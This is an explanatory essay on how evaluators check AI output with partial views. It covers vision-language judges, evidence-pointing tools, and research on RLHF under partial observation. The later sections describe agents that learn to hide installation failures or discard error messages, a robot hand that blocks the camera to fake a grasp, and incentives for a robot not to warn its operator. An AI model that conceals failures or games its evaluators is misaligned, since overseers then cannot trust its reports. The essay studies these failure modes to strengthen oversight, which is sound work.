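Developers also give the image to a second vision-language model and have it judge the first one's answer. Such judges did poorly in early tests. *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,250 pairs of answers in which people had confirmed which was better. GPT-4o chose the better answer 65.4% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. On a set of 5,211 pairs that Yasunaga and colleagues published in 2025, the best judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were right 72% of the time.

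To make VL-RewardBench hard, the researchers built most of it from pairs that four small models had all misjudged, so the scores don't show how often a judge would be wrong on ordinary answers. This filtering also weakens one of the paper's main conclusions, that perception was a bigger problem for judges than reasoning. Judges failed on more than 67% of the pairs that depended on recognising what was in the image, compared with 41.8% of those that depended on reasoning. But the reasoning pairs hadn't gone through the same filter, so some of the difference may reflect how the researchers chose the pairs.

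Training did help. When the researchers used a 7-billion-parameter model with specific training in judging, its accuracy was 14.7 percentage points higher.

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested four newer judges: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5. They started with good answers to questions about images and had a model insert errors, such as changing a dalmatian to a labrador. People reviewed every change and separated real errors from harmless changes, such as paraphrases. The benchmark also has a second set, in which the outputs were generated images. Together, the two sets contain over 4,000 altered outputs and 40 kinds of change.

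The judges had the image and either scored a single answer, chose between the original and the altered answer, or scored the altered answer with the original as a reference. The table shows how often a change had no effect on the verdict for answers about images, as a range across judges and prompts. An ideal judge would have 0% in the first column and 100% in the second.

| Method | Errors with no effect | Harmless changes with no effect |
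|---|---|---|
| Scoring one answer | 24.6–47.6% | 25.8–50.0% |
| Choosing between two | 11.6–22.8% | 12.0–22.5% |
| Scoring against a reference | 15.1–21.8% | 17.3–26.1% |

Khan and colleagues recommend choosing between two answers, because this method let the fewest errors through. The second column makes that recommendation less convincing. Harmless changes affected the judges' choices almost as often as errors did. A judge that always picked the original would have a perfect 0% in the first column without being able to recognise a single error. (Some of the harmless changes may have made the answer slightly worse, since they began as attempts to insert an error. That would excuse some of the judges' choices.)

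Choosing between two answers is also easier in this test than in normal use. The two answers are nearly identical apart from the inserted change, so comparing them shows the judge where to look. Someone judging real output rarely has a correct version to compare it with, and two answers from a model may share an error.

The judges did worse with generated images. When they scored a single image, errors had no effect on the score in up to 56.3% of cases.

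### What more time, training and tools can repair

More time can help when an evaluator has put in too little effort, but it's less clear that it helps with inattention, since many of the radiologists looked at the gorilla and still missed it. More time doesn't reliably help AI judges either. When Khan and colleagues let AI judges reason for longer, the judges got better at scoring single answers about images but generally got worse at choosing between two answers.

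Training supplies missing knowledge but may not protect against inattention. Hults and colleagues describe an online survey in which 699 anaesthesiologists and trainees reviewed simulated cases, one with a gorilla's head in a chest X-ray. Only 4.9% reported the gorilla, including 5.4% of those with up to five years of experience and 2.7% of those with 16 or more. So few people noticed it that this difference doesn't show that experience makes people less likely to notice.

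Changing the task seems to work better. Hults and colleagues suggest a second review by someone with different expectations or goals, who might be looking for what the first reviewer didn't expect. For a model's image descriptions, one person could check the claims while another describes the image without reading the model's version. Any important object that appears only in that person's description would be worth checking.

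*Why we still miss breast cancers*, a 2026 review, recommends checklists and a second reader, and suggests that AI could be the second reader because it doesn't get tired or distracted. But an AI reader can have its own blind spots, as the tests of AI judges show.

Tools that direct attention to some things can make people miss others. In one experiment that Hults and colleagues review, surgeons and trainees steered a camera through a model of a head that contained a stray screw and a misplaced optic nerve. Of the 17 who used an ordinary display, 12 noticed at least one of the two. The 15 whose display outlined the anatomy steered more accurately, but only one of them noticed either.

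Measurement can make some hidden features visible. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work that measured known features of retinal photographs, such as the paths of blood vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour around it. A simple statistical model predicted the sex of young adults from these measurements with an AUC of 0.78. Models that used the whole photograph have reached 0.93 and 0.97 on other data. A person can inspect and question a measurement such as "the optic disc is more oval", but the measurements seem to capture only part of what those models use.

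Looking at an image, however carefully, can't show whether the model used it. An evaluator who can run the model again can remove the image, or swap it for one with a green banana, and see whether the answer changes. This tests the model rather than a single output, and someone with only the photograph and the finished answer can't do it.

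## Pointing the evaluator to the relevant evidence

Someone judging a single finished answer often can't rerun the model, and may mostly need to know where to look. In the bridge example, an evaluator with ten minutes had an even chance of reaching the right page of the report. If the model named that page, the chance would be close to 1. Psychologists had measured how much it helps when one person points something out to another well before anyone was checking language models.

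### How partners establish understanding

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, use "grounding" to mean the process by which two people come to share the belief that the listener has understood. (AI researchers use the same word for tying a statement to evidence that someone can inspect.) The speaker first presents something, and the listener then accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. In one recorded conversation, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she says "no". He can't tell that she has understood his question until she begins to answer it.

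People look for positive evidence like this rather than taking silence as understanding. A nod or continued attention also counts. They aim to understand each other well enough for their purpose, and some purposes require more than others. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number back more than 70% of the time, but few people would repeat gossip back.

Clark and Brennan argue that partners try to keep their combined effort low, and that this effort depends on the medium. Pointing takes almost no effort when both people are in the same place. In one of their examples, a person with a photograph of a flower patch hears a question about the colour of "this flower", points, and asks, "You mean this one?" On the telephone, the two would have to describe the flower until they were sure they meant the same one.

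### What a shared view saves

Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, measured the saving with Lego. In each of 28 pairs of students, one student (the director) had ten finished models and told the other (the builder) how to copy them. For half the pairs, a low barrier hid the builder's blocks from the director.

Pairs took an average of 90 seconds per model when the director could see the blocks and 194 seconds when they couldn't. Accuracy hardly differed, with five of 140 models wrong with the view and seven of 140 without it. Pairs without the view compensated by talking more, using 450 words per model instead of 213. On the one model the researchers timed in detail, checking took 21% of the time without the view and 5% with it. Whether the partners could see each other's faces made no significant difference.

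In ten more pairs, the builder worked from a tape recording of the director's instructions and could pause and rewind it but not ask questions. These builders got 39% of the models wrong, compared with 5% for pairs who could talk but not see the blocks. One builder got all ten models wrong. Another person given the same tape got nine wrong, so most of the fault was probably in the instructions, and the director had no way to notice.

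In *Language Efficiency and Visual Technology* (2004), Gergle, Kraut and Fussell moved the task to computer screens and varied how quickly the view updated. A helper with a picture of a finished puzzle guided a worker, who chose and arranged four pieces. The same researchers report a similar experiment in *Using Visual Information for Grounding and Awareness in Collaborative Tasks* (2013). Each experiment had 12 pairs, and the table gives the average time per puzzle.

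| Helper's view of the worker's puzzle | 2004 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 52.3 s | 51.3 s |
| Three seconds late | 69.6 s | 69.0 s |
| None | 76.7 s | 74.6 s |

A three-second delay thus removed most of the benefit. In other work, the researchers found that communication began to break down once the delay passed 950 milliseconds. Pairs solved nearly all the puzzles correctly in every condition, so these experiments, too, mainly show differences in how long the pairs took. The view helped most when the pieces were hard to describe because they had tartan patterns or slowly changed colour.

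A further experiment with 32 pairs shows that seeing the same thing helps less when two people see it from different orientations. For some puzzles, the helper saw both the worker's area and the target flipped and rotated. The helper could still tell when a piece was in the wrong place, but "left" no longer meant the same thing to both people. Pairs took 85.9 seconds per puzzle with rotated views and 37.1 seconds with aligned ones.

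### What carries over to checking a model

Pointing should save an evaluator time for the same reason it saved the helpers time, especially with evidence that is hard to describe, such as one cell in a table of displacement readings. As with the rotated puzzles, an evaluator who has the same document as the model can still look in the wrong place, for example if the model cites page 93 by the PDF's numbering and the evaluator goes by the printed page numbers.

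Detecting errors early is also useful when overseeing agents. A director who saw the builder pick up the wrong block could object before the builder added it to the structure. Similarly, a person watching an agent copy invoices could stop it at the first invented amount, when only one row needs correcting. A three-second delay doesn't matter to someone reviewing a finished log.

The finding that errors stayed rare without a shared view is harder to apply to AI oversight. The builders could see their own blocks and describe them accurately, so their descriptions were a good substitute for seeing the blocks. An evaluator without the inspection report can only question the AI model, which may repeat its misreading. The director also had a finished block model to compare with the copy, whereas an evaluator seldom has a correct answer to compare with the AI model's.

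Grounding in Clark and Brennan's sense also concerns whether people understand each other, not whether what they say is true. If a director had misread the finished model, the pair could have understood each other and still built the wrong thing.

Finally, the partners were cooperative. Builders held up blocks for inspection because they wanted to know whether they had the right one. A language model may instead pick the passage that best fits its answer, rather than the one most likely to expose its mistake, as the story model did when it quoted "beyond the stars" to argue that the Belphins were aliens. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because a model that has reached a wrong answer will tend to select the passages that led it there.

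### Four ways to point

A model or a separate tool can direct an evaluator to evidence in several ways. Software can check part of each one.

| Device | What software can check | What the person must still judge |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quotation | The words appear in the source | Whether they support the claim, and whether other text changes their meaning |
| Citation | The document and page exist | Whether the page supports the sentence |
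| Highlighted source sentences | The sentences come from the source | Whether they are enough to settle the claim |
| Point or box on an image | The location is inside the image, and the number of points matches the number claimed | What is at that location, and whether something elsewhere matters |

The check on quotations is the strictest, because an invented quotation will fail it. A genuine quotation will also fail if the model has corrected a typing error or the source splits a word across two lines. But all four checks establish only that the evidence exists. The evaluator still has to make the judgment in the right-hand column, though with much less to read.

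### Highlighted sentences

In *GENAUDIT*, Krishna, Wallace and colleagues (2024) built and tested a tool that highlights evidence for summaries. It shows the source document beside the summary. For each summary sentence, a model lists the relevant source sentences by number and suggests a corrected version. The evaluator can hover over a marker to highlight the evidence and accept or reject each correction.

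The researchers first had people assess the tool's output on summaries by eight language models. The 90 source documents were BBC news articles, transcripts of doctors' appointments and Reddit posts. About 4% of the words in the summaries were wrong.

- The tool flagged 40% of the wrong words, and 95% of the words it flagged really were wrong.
- It found 91% of the relevant source sentences, and 95% of the sentences it highlighted were relevant.
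- For 86% of summary sentences, the highlighted evidence was sufficient to judge them.

The tool was therefore much better at finding relevant evidence than at finding errors. The 40% may be too high, because the people who looked for errors the tool had missed could see its suggestions as they worked, and any error they missed too wasn't counted.

For the remaining 14% of sentences, an evaluator who reads only the highlights has too little evidence and may not realise it, as with the nine-sentence extracts from news articles.

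In a second study, people had three minutes to find errors in a summary of a news article. They found 62.2% of the wrong words without the tool and 79.4% with it, which is a large improvement for a tool that doesn't give them any new evidence.

The gain would probably be smaller in ordinary use. The study had only four participants, chosen as the best performers among 23 candidates. A model had inserted the errors deliberately. The tool also worked best on news. In the first study, it flagged 55% of the wrong words in news summaries but only 23% in summaries of Reddit posts. Finally, participants saw the highlighted evidence and the suggested corrections together, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the wrong word marked in red rather than from reading the source more efficiently.

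Krishna and colleagues could make the tool flag more errors, at a price. At one setting it caught about 60% of the wrong words, but only 40% of its flags were correct. For a set of summaries with 100 wrong words, that works out as follows:

```
usual setting:     40 wrong words caught,  about 2 false alarms
sensitive setting: 60 wrong words caught, about 90 false alarms
```

An evaluator with three minutes might well do worse with the second list, because they would spend most of that time checking words that were fine.

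### When pointing makes an answer more convincing

In *HoT* (2025), a model highlights facts in a question and the parts of its reasoning that refer to them. People had up to two minutes to decide whether each answer was right. The highlights cut the time they took by nearly 25%, to about 47 seconds, but also tended to make them believe the answer was correct.

The paper estimates that highlights would still improve people's accuracy on real datasets, because models are right more often than they are wrong. But overall accuracy can rise while people catch fewer errors, as with ChatGPT's explanations of Wikipedia claims.

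Si and colleagues also tested whether showing ChatGPT's explanation beside the retrieved passages would combine the speed of the explanation with the safety of the source. People who saw both did no better than people who saw only the passages. The passages alone seem the better aid for catching a model's errors, since people who saw only the explanation usually followed it when it was wrong. It might help more to have the evaluator reach a verdict from the passages before seeing the explanation, but the experiment doesn't show that.

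### Citations

Evaluators do more work with a citation than with a quotation or a highlight, because they have to open the source and find the relevant part. The citation also has to point to the right source.

*Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations* (Xing, Baldwin and Lau, 2024) tested how well language models cite their evidence. Three models wrote explanations of verdicts on 100 political claims, citing numbered passages as evidence. The researchers then deleted the citations to one passage in each explanation and asked people which sentences should cite it. If the model had cited well, people should choose the sentences that originally cited the passage.

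The best result was for GPT-4 when it had selected the passages itself. Of the sentences people chose, 72% had originally cited the passage, and people found 79% of all the sentences that had cited it. The F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 0.74, compared with 0.49 for a small version of Llama 2, which sometimes copied the example citations from its instructions.

Xing and colleagues conclude that many of the citations were unfaithful, but a score of 0.74 doesn't mean that 26% were wrong. If a passage supports two sentences and the model cited it after only one, a careful reader will choose both, which lowers the score. The models were also told to use every passage, which may have led to some strained citations. They date from 2023, so their scores are of limited use for judging current models.

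Even accurate measurements of citations would leave open how much they help, because a citation that nobody opens adds nothing to the check. Suppose an answer has 20 citations, two of which don't support what they are attached to, and an evaluator opens four at random:

```
chance of opening at least one bad citation
    = 1 − (18/20 × 17/19 × 16/18 × 15/17)
    ≈ 37%
```

In the other 63% of cases, the evaluator opens four good citations and will probably trust the rest more as a result. Spot checks like this are better for estimating how reliable a model's citations are across many answers than for finding bad citations in a single answer.

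### Points and boxes on images

On an image, a point or a box can replace a long description of where to look. In the market photograph, the model's description had five crates when there were four. If the model had to put a point on each crate, the fifth point would land on something else or on a crate that already had one. A box around the supposed dog would contain the canvas bag. Both errors would be easier to notice than in the text alone.

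Some claims can't be checked by looking at one part of a picture. The evidence for "there are no children in the picture" is the whole picture. If a description leaves out a woman in the picture, there will also be no box around her to direct the evaluator's attention. An evaluator who looks only inside the boxes is also searching narrowly, as radiologists were when they missed a large breast mass.

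A box can mark the right part of an image even if the model didn't use that part. *Surfacing Structure in Documents through AI-Generated Cross-Modal Links* (Hwang, Kambhamettu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reading tool that puts clickable points on the figures in research papers and links them to the text. One model names the important elements of a figure, and a second model, Molmo, finds their coordinates, because neither could do both jobs well enough at the time. Each point therefore shows where Molmo located the element, which may not be the part of the figure the first model relied on.

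People who read a paper with this tool scored significantly higher on a quiz about it and showed no sign of needing more time. This is good evidence that links between text and images help people understand a document. Noticing that a description is wrong is a different task, and readers who trust the links might be worse at it.

### When an accurate quotation misleads

Suppose a model writes that the bearings on the north side of the bridge are sound, and quotes the inspection report: "Both bearings stayed within their limits in every reading from March to December." The quotation is exact and the page number is right. But the report (invented, like the rest of the example) continues:

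> In January, the eastern bearing exceeded its limit on nine days. It needs replacing.

Software that compares the quotation with the report will find a perfect match. An evaluator who reads only the quotation has good reason to accept the claim, but will reject it after reading the next two sentences in the report.

A tool could show a few sentences on either side of every quotation. That would be enough here, but not if the deciding sentence were in an appendix 40 pages later, explaining that the crew had fitted the sensors to the wrong bearings.

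Another remedy is to rewrite the evidence so that it makes sense by itself. *From Articles to Premises* (Sahitaj, Kolanowski et al., 2026) did this with sentences from 13,106 fact-checking articles. A sentence such as "He took office in 2019" is of little use outside its article, so a language model added the name and the office. Rewritten sentences were easier to find with a search, by up to 30% on a standard measure. But they no longer appear word for word in the source, so the exact-match check fails and someone has to judge whether the rewriting is faithful. The rewriting also mainly fills in what a sentence refers to, and nothing in the example sentence would prompt the model to add that the man resigned a week later.

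Whether pointing helps overall therefore depends on where the deciding evidence is. Take the evaluator from the first section, who had an even chance of reaching the right page and would recognise the error nine times out of ten once there. Suppose that with a quotation they always read the quoted passage, but then have only a one in ten chance of reading anything else that matters (the numbers are again invented):

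```
no quotation:                                 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45
quotation, error visible in quoted passage:   1.0 × 0.9 = 0.90
quotation, deciding sentence elsewhere:       0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09
```

Quoting passages to the evaluator doubles the chance of catching an error that is visible in them, but cuts the chance of catching any other error to a fifth of what it was, because the evaluator stops looking. With these numbers, quotations help on balance only if more than about 44% of the model's errors are visible in the passages it quotes.

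The evaluator can improve those odds by using some of the time saved to search the report themselves, for example for every mention of "bearing". Someone else with the report could also look for what the model left out. This is part of the reasoning behind debates in which both sides can show the judge verified quotations.

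## Training a model on judgments made from a partial view

An evaluator who wrongly accepts an answer makes one mistake, but if developers train a model on many such judgments, the model may learn to produce whatever evaluators wrongly accept.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case in which a person watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and picked the clip that came closer to the goal. One robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, made in less than an hour. Another robot, which was supposed to grasp an object, put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

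The agent could have learned this without any plan to deceive. In this method, the agent starts by acting at random. If some random movements put the hand in front of the object and the evaluator preferred those clips, training would have made those movements more common.

The flat video left out depth. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes a hypothetical case where this kind of repair may not be enough. An AI guards a diamond in a vault, and people check on the diamond through a camera. If someone takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the video looks the same. People who reward the AI whenever they see a diamond will reward it whether the diamond is still there or has been stolen.

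More sensors would help up to a point. A commenter on the Alignment Forum, demus demore, suggested checking how the diamond reflects and refracts light, for example when a lamp comes on at the side of the room. That would expose a photograph, but not a screen showing the right reflections. The 2021 report instead addresses how to get the AI to reveal what it has worked out about the diamond, rather than what a person watching the video would conclude.

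*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes that as an unsolved problem. The paper itself studies what RLHF teaches a model when evaluators see only part of what happened.

### What comparisons reveal

Their model is easiest to follow if the evaluator first sees everything. Call everything that happens in one attempt at a task a run. The return of a run, G, is how good it is by the evaluator's own standards. When evaluators compare two runs, they usually prefer the better one, and they do so more reliably when the difference is large:

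```
chance of preferring run s to run t = σ(β × (G(s) − G(t)))
```

As before, σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The number β is higher for a more consistent evaluator. Suppose β is 1 and the evaluator prefers s to t 73% of the time. Only a difference of 1 produces that percentage, so G(s) must be 1 higher than G(t).

With enough comparisons, developers can work out the difference between any two returns. They can't tell whether two returns are 3 and 2 or 103 and 102, but adding the same constant to every return doesn't change which behaviour is best.

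Now suppose the evaluator sees only an observation of the run, o(s), such as a log or a video. Several runs may produce the same observation, so the evaluator has to guess which one took place. Write B(s′ given o) for the probability they give to run s′ after seeing o. Lang and colleagues assume that they judge the observation by the return they expect:

```
G_obs(s) = sum over all runs s′ of  B(s′ given o(s)) × G(s′)
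```

G_obs(s) is the apparent return, meaning how good run s looks. Standard RLHF treats each comparison as if the evaluator had seen the runs themselves. So if a run always produces the same observation, the reward model learns G_obs instead of G, again up to a constant. Training then favours the policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) with the highest average apparent return. DPO has the same problem, although it has no separate reward model.

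An evaluator can be wrong in either direction:

```
overestimation error  = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))
underestimation error = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))
```

### When hiding a failure pays

Here is a constructed example. An agent has tried to install a program and failed, and it can either leave the error message in the log or hide it. By the evaluator's standards, a visible failure is worth −1, a hidden failure −2 and no attempt 0. When the log is blank, the evaluator gives a hidden failure a probability of 0.1 and otherwise assumes that the agent made no attempt. A blank log therefore looks like:

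```
0.1 × (−2) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.2
```

| What happened | Log | True return | Apparent return | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible failure | Error message | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden failure | Blank | −2 | −0.2 | 1.8 | 0 |
| No attempt | Blank | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The hidden failure is the worst outcome, but it looks better than the visible one, so training will favour hiding. (Making no attempt looks just as good as hiding. In a real task, the chance of success would give the agent a reason to try.)

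If the evaluator assigns probability p to a blank log concealing a failure, it scores the log at −2p. The agent therefore does better by hiding a failure than by reporting it whenever p is below 0.5.

Lang and colleagues analyse a similar case in which the agent installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips. The agent can add a short instruction that discards error messages. In the version they used for experiments, a visible failure scores 5 points lower than not trying, and a hidden failure scores 1 point lower still. The agent then gains by hiding a failure unless the evaluator's suspicion is above 5/6 (about 83%). This threshold rises as people mind concealment less compared with failure.

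The evaluator's 10% estimate might have been accurate at first, because few agents hid failures. Once training has made hiding common, many more blank logs will conceal failures, and 10% will be far too low. Lang and colleagues prove that if the evaluator knew the agent's current policy and reasoned perfectly about it, the average apparent return would equal the average true return. They consider this assumption unrealistic, but the result shows that the incentive depends on evaluators not fully updating their beliefs as the agent's behavior changes.

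### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues name two ways that training a model on judgments made from a partial view can go wrong. They define each by comparing the trained policy with a reference policy, normally the one with the best true return.

- **Deceptive inflation:** the trained policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher average apparent return.
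- **Overjustification:** the trained policy has a lower average underestimation error and a lower average true return.

In the constructed example, hiding the failure is deceptive inflation relative to the reference of reporting it, because hiding it raises the overestimation error from 0 to 1.8 and the apparent return from −1 to −0.2. The definition doesn't depend on intention, so a robot hand that blocks the camera could also meet it.

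Overjustification is a less obvious problem because it makes the evaluator better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who has an hour a week with an adviser and spends all of it going through last week's work. The adviser learns exactly what the student did, but the two of them have no time left to discuss what to do next.

In their software example, an agent has installed Python and can now install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the installer logs only errors, so a blank log could mean that NumPy installed without errors or that the agent skipped it. The agent can also request a verbose log, which proves that the installation worked, but the evaluator would rather not read it.

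The returns below follow from the paper's formulas, with the return for skipping NumPy set to 0. A quiet success is worth 5, a success with a verbose log 4 and a failure −1. The installation succeeds half the time. The sceptical evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a blank log means success, and the trusting one thinks the chance is 90%.

| Policy | True average return | Apparent return, sceptical evaluator | Apparent return, trusting evaluator |
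|---|---|---|---|
| Install quietly | 2.0 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install with a verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skip NumPy | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The sceptic values a blank log at only 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Installing quietly produces a blank log half the time and an error half the time, so the sceptic values it at −0.25 on average. Training on the sceptic's judgments therefore selects the verbose log, which shows that the agent did the work but lowers its true return by half a point. Training on the trusting evaluator's judgments selects skipping NumPy, because that evaluator treats a blank log as success.

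No level of trust between these two would fix the problem. Skipping always looks better because it always produces a blank log, while installing quietly sometimes produces an error.

Judging by a different rule may not help either. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which no rule for choosing between the observations leads to the best policy, because any rule has to treat two outcomes the same if they produce the same observation, even when one is much better.

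### Why at least one of them must occur

The paper's main theorem covers cases where a given run always produces the same observation. In these cases, if one policy has the best true return but not the best apparent return, and another has the best apparent return but not the best true return, the second must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the first.

The proof is short. An evaluator can't overestimate and underestimate the same run, so for every run:

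```
overestimation error − underestimation error = G_obs − G
```

The equation also holds for averages over a policy's runs. The second policy looks better than the first but is actually worse, so the right-hand side is larger for it, and the left-hand side must be larger too. The second policy therefore has a higher overestimation error or a lower underestimation error than the first. A higher overestimation error combined with a better appearance is deceptive inflation, and a lower underestimation error combined with a worse true return is overjustification.

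In the NumPy example, the sceptic underestimates the quiet installation by 2.25 on average and does not underestimate the verbose one. The trusting evaluator overestimates skipping by 4.5. Skipping also counts as overjustification because the trusting evaluator would have slightly underestimated the quiet installation, though the term fits poorly when the agent does nothing.

The proof assumes very little about the evaluator. It would work for any mistaken score on the same scale as the true return, including one from a person who saw everything and misunderstood it. Because it is so general, the theorem doesn't predict how large the errors will be or how often training will produce a policy that exploits them. Those depend on what evaluators believe and what the agent can do.

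### Working backwards from what the evaluator believed

Developers could try to correct for the evaluator's limited view. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) explains the idea with the robot hand. If the evaluator approved a clip because they believed the hand had grasped the object, their approval is good evidence that they value grasping. Developers who knew about that belief could reward actual grasping instead of a hand position that looked like grasping.

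In the 2024 model, this means looking for a return function that explains the comparisons once the evaluator's beliefs are taken into account. Sometimes more than one does. Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds, and the log looks the same whether or not the agent had turned off error messages. The evaluator values both outcomes at 11 and thinks there is an 80% chance that the messages were on (the 80% is invented). Developers can't distinguish these two possibilities:

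```
                    messages on   messages off
true values:          0.8 × 11  +   0.2 × 11  =  11
alternative values:   0.8 × 10  +   0.2 × 15  =  11
```

The log is worth 11 either way, so the evaluator would make the same comparisons. A system that learned the alternative values would have a reason to turn off error messages, even though the developers had modelled the evaluator's beliefs perfectly.

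Lang and colleagues call this remaining freedom the ambiguity. It consists of the changes to the return function that average to zero under the evaluator's beliefs for every observation. They count only changes that could come from per-step rewards, because in their model a run's return is the sum of those rewards.

That restriction removes the ambiguity in the NumPy example. A blank log still has two possible explanations, but developers can work out the value of stopping after Python by comparing other logs. If they also know how likely the evaluator thought each explanation was, they can calculate the value of a quiet success.

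The researchers tested the correction on a simulated evaluator whose choices followed their formula. They set the penalty for hiding a failure or for a verbose log to 1.

| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's belief about a blank log | Standard training chose | Training with the belief model chose | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hide errors | Hide errors | Install openly |
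| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Install openly | Stop after the drivers | Stop after the drivers |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | Skip NumPy | Install quietly | Install quietly |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | Install with a verbose log | Install quietly | Install quietly |

Standard training failed in all four cases, and the correction fixed three. The remaining failure involved ambiguity. Ambiguity also remained in the second row, but the correction worked there, which Lang and colleagues attribute to luck.

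The second row also shows how too much suspicion can cause bad behavior. The installation will probably fail, so the agent should stop after the drivers. But the evaluator would take the resulting blank log as a sign of a hidden failure. Standard training therefore produces an agent that attempts the installation openly to show that it isn't hiding anything, even though the attempt usually fails.

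These experiments are a useful check on the theory. In further tests, the trained agent switched from one behaviour to another almost exactly where the formulas predicted. But the tasks have only a few possible runs, and the developers knew the evaluator's beliefs because they had specified them. With real people, developers would have to estimate those beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the estimate cause only small errors in the inferred return, but their proof covers only cases without ambiguity.

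They also mention a less demanding approach, combining a few labor-intensive judgments made with full evidence and many quick ones made without it. For the agent copying invoices, someone might check every row of a few spreadsheets while others look only at the finished file. Adding white lines to the robot video was simpler still. Developers who can supply the missing evidence don't need to work out what evaluators imagined in its place.

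### A flaw the evaluator had in view

Nobody can list every possible run of a complicated system, let alone assign a probability to each, so Lang and Forré describe an evaluator's beliefs in terms of features. An evaluator reading a program might care whether it works, whether it is simple, and whether it has syntax errors or a security flaw. The return is the sum of these features, each multiplied by how much the evaluator values it, and the feedback depends on the features the evaluator believes are there.

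This version also covers skill gaps. In one of their examples, the evaluator can read all of the code but misses a security flaw. Suppose they value working code at +2 and a security flaw at −5 (the values are invented):

| Program | Features it has | Features the evaluator believes it has | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Works, has a flaw | Works | +2 |
| B | Works, has a flaw | Works, has a flaw | −3 |

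If evaluators rate only program A, developers can't tell from the feedback how the evaluators value security flaws, because a return function that rewards flaws would fit the feedback as well as one that punishes them. If the evaluators also rate program B, and developers know that they noticed the flaw in B but missed it in A, the developers can infer that working code is worth 2 and a flaw is worth −5, so working code with a flaw is worth 2 − 5 = −3.

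This can work even if the evaluator gets no better at finding flaws, but the developers need to know that A has a flaw and that the evaluator missed it. If they could find such flaws reliably, they could just point them out.

Lang and Forré suggest that a large AI model might supply this knowledge, because its internal representations may contain most of the concepts people use, even if nobody has labelled them. Developers would need a model that can represent any combination of values and feedback that the evaluator's true beliefs allow, rather than an exact copy of those beliefs. They would also need enough feedback to remove the ambiguity. Researchers have found features inside language models that people can interpret, which gives the proposal some support. But Lang and Forré call it preliminary, and their paper doesn't test it on people or on a trained model.

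### When the AI can ask before acting

In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, Tong (2026) studies oversight while a system is running rather than during training. In this setting, the AI knows more about the action it proposes, and the person knows more about what they want.

In the main example, a warehouse robot proposes to take an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, which the operator can't see from the floor. For this operator, the action is worth +430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard:

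```
0.7 × 430 + 0.3 × (−840) = +49
```

The action looks worthwhile, so the operator would approve it. Asking first would lower the payoff by 100 in this example without changing the decision, so the robot doesn't ask and takes an action whose expected value is −840.

The outcome changes if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The operator can then infer from the question alone that the value is −840, and stops the action without needing to see the bracket or know anything about shelves.

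Without that understanding, the operator would step in only if they already thought the chance of a hazard was above 34%. With it, whether the robot should ask about a hazard it has found depends on how likely the operator is to mind, not on how rare hazards are. The robot doesn't know whether this operator cares more about safety or speed, so with the numbers assumed here, it should ask if the chance that they would want to stop the action is above about 12%.

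An operator who doesn't treat the question as a warning will still become suspicious of fast retrievals after enough stacks have toppled. Tong also analyses an operator who approves the action the first time the robot asks but takes the question into account from the next round on.

The game assumes that the robot and the operator share the same goal, so the robot gains nothing by concealing a hazard. Training on the operator's approval could make that assumption false. If an operator disliked interruptions and rated the robot from a dashboard showing how quickly it picked up items, a robot that rarely asked questions might score better, at least until an item fell. Questions are a reliable warning only if training hasn't given the robot a reason to keep quiet, or to ask so often that the operator stops paying attention.

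### How well the assumptions fit real evaluators

In their 2024 model, Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator calculates expected returns and makes only random mistakes. Real evaluators also favour answers for reasons such as length and a confident tone. Lang and colleagues call their assumption optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad as those in the model. That seems reasonable for the main theorem, whose proof doesn't depend on where the mistaken scores come from. The belief correction is more fragile, because it could treat a preference for long answers as a belief about what the agent did.

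The model also has one evaluator with fixed beliefs, while real training data usually combines the judgments of many people, who may disagree about whether a blank log is suspicious or reassuring. Evaluators might also learn from experience, which would weaken the incentive to hide failures, but only if they find out about the failures they missed. The blind participants who judged product names in Hong and Kacorri's study got no better at catching errors in a second round.

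The main theorem fits some kinds of oversight better than others. It assumes that the same run always produces the same observation, which is nearly true of a log or a camera recording. It doesn't fit a reviewer who opens a few random pages, because the same run can leave that reviewer with different evidence each time. Random checks also make it riskier for the agent to hide something, since it can't know in advance which part of the run the reviewer will see.

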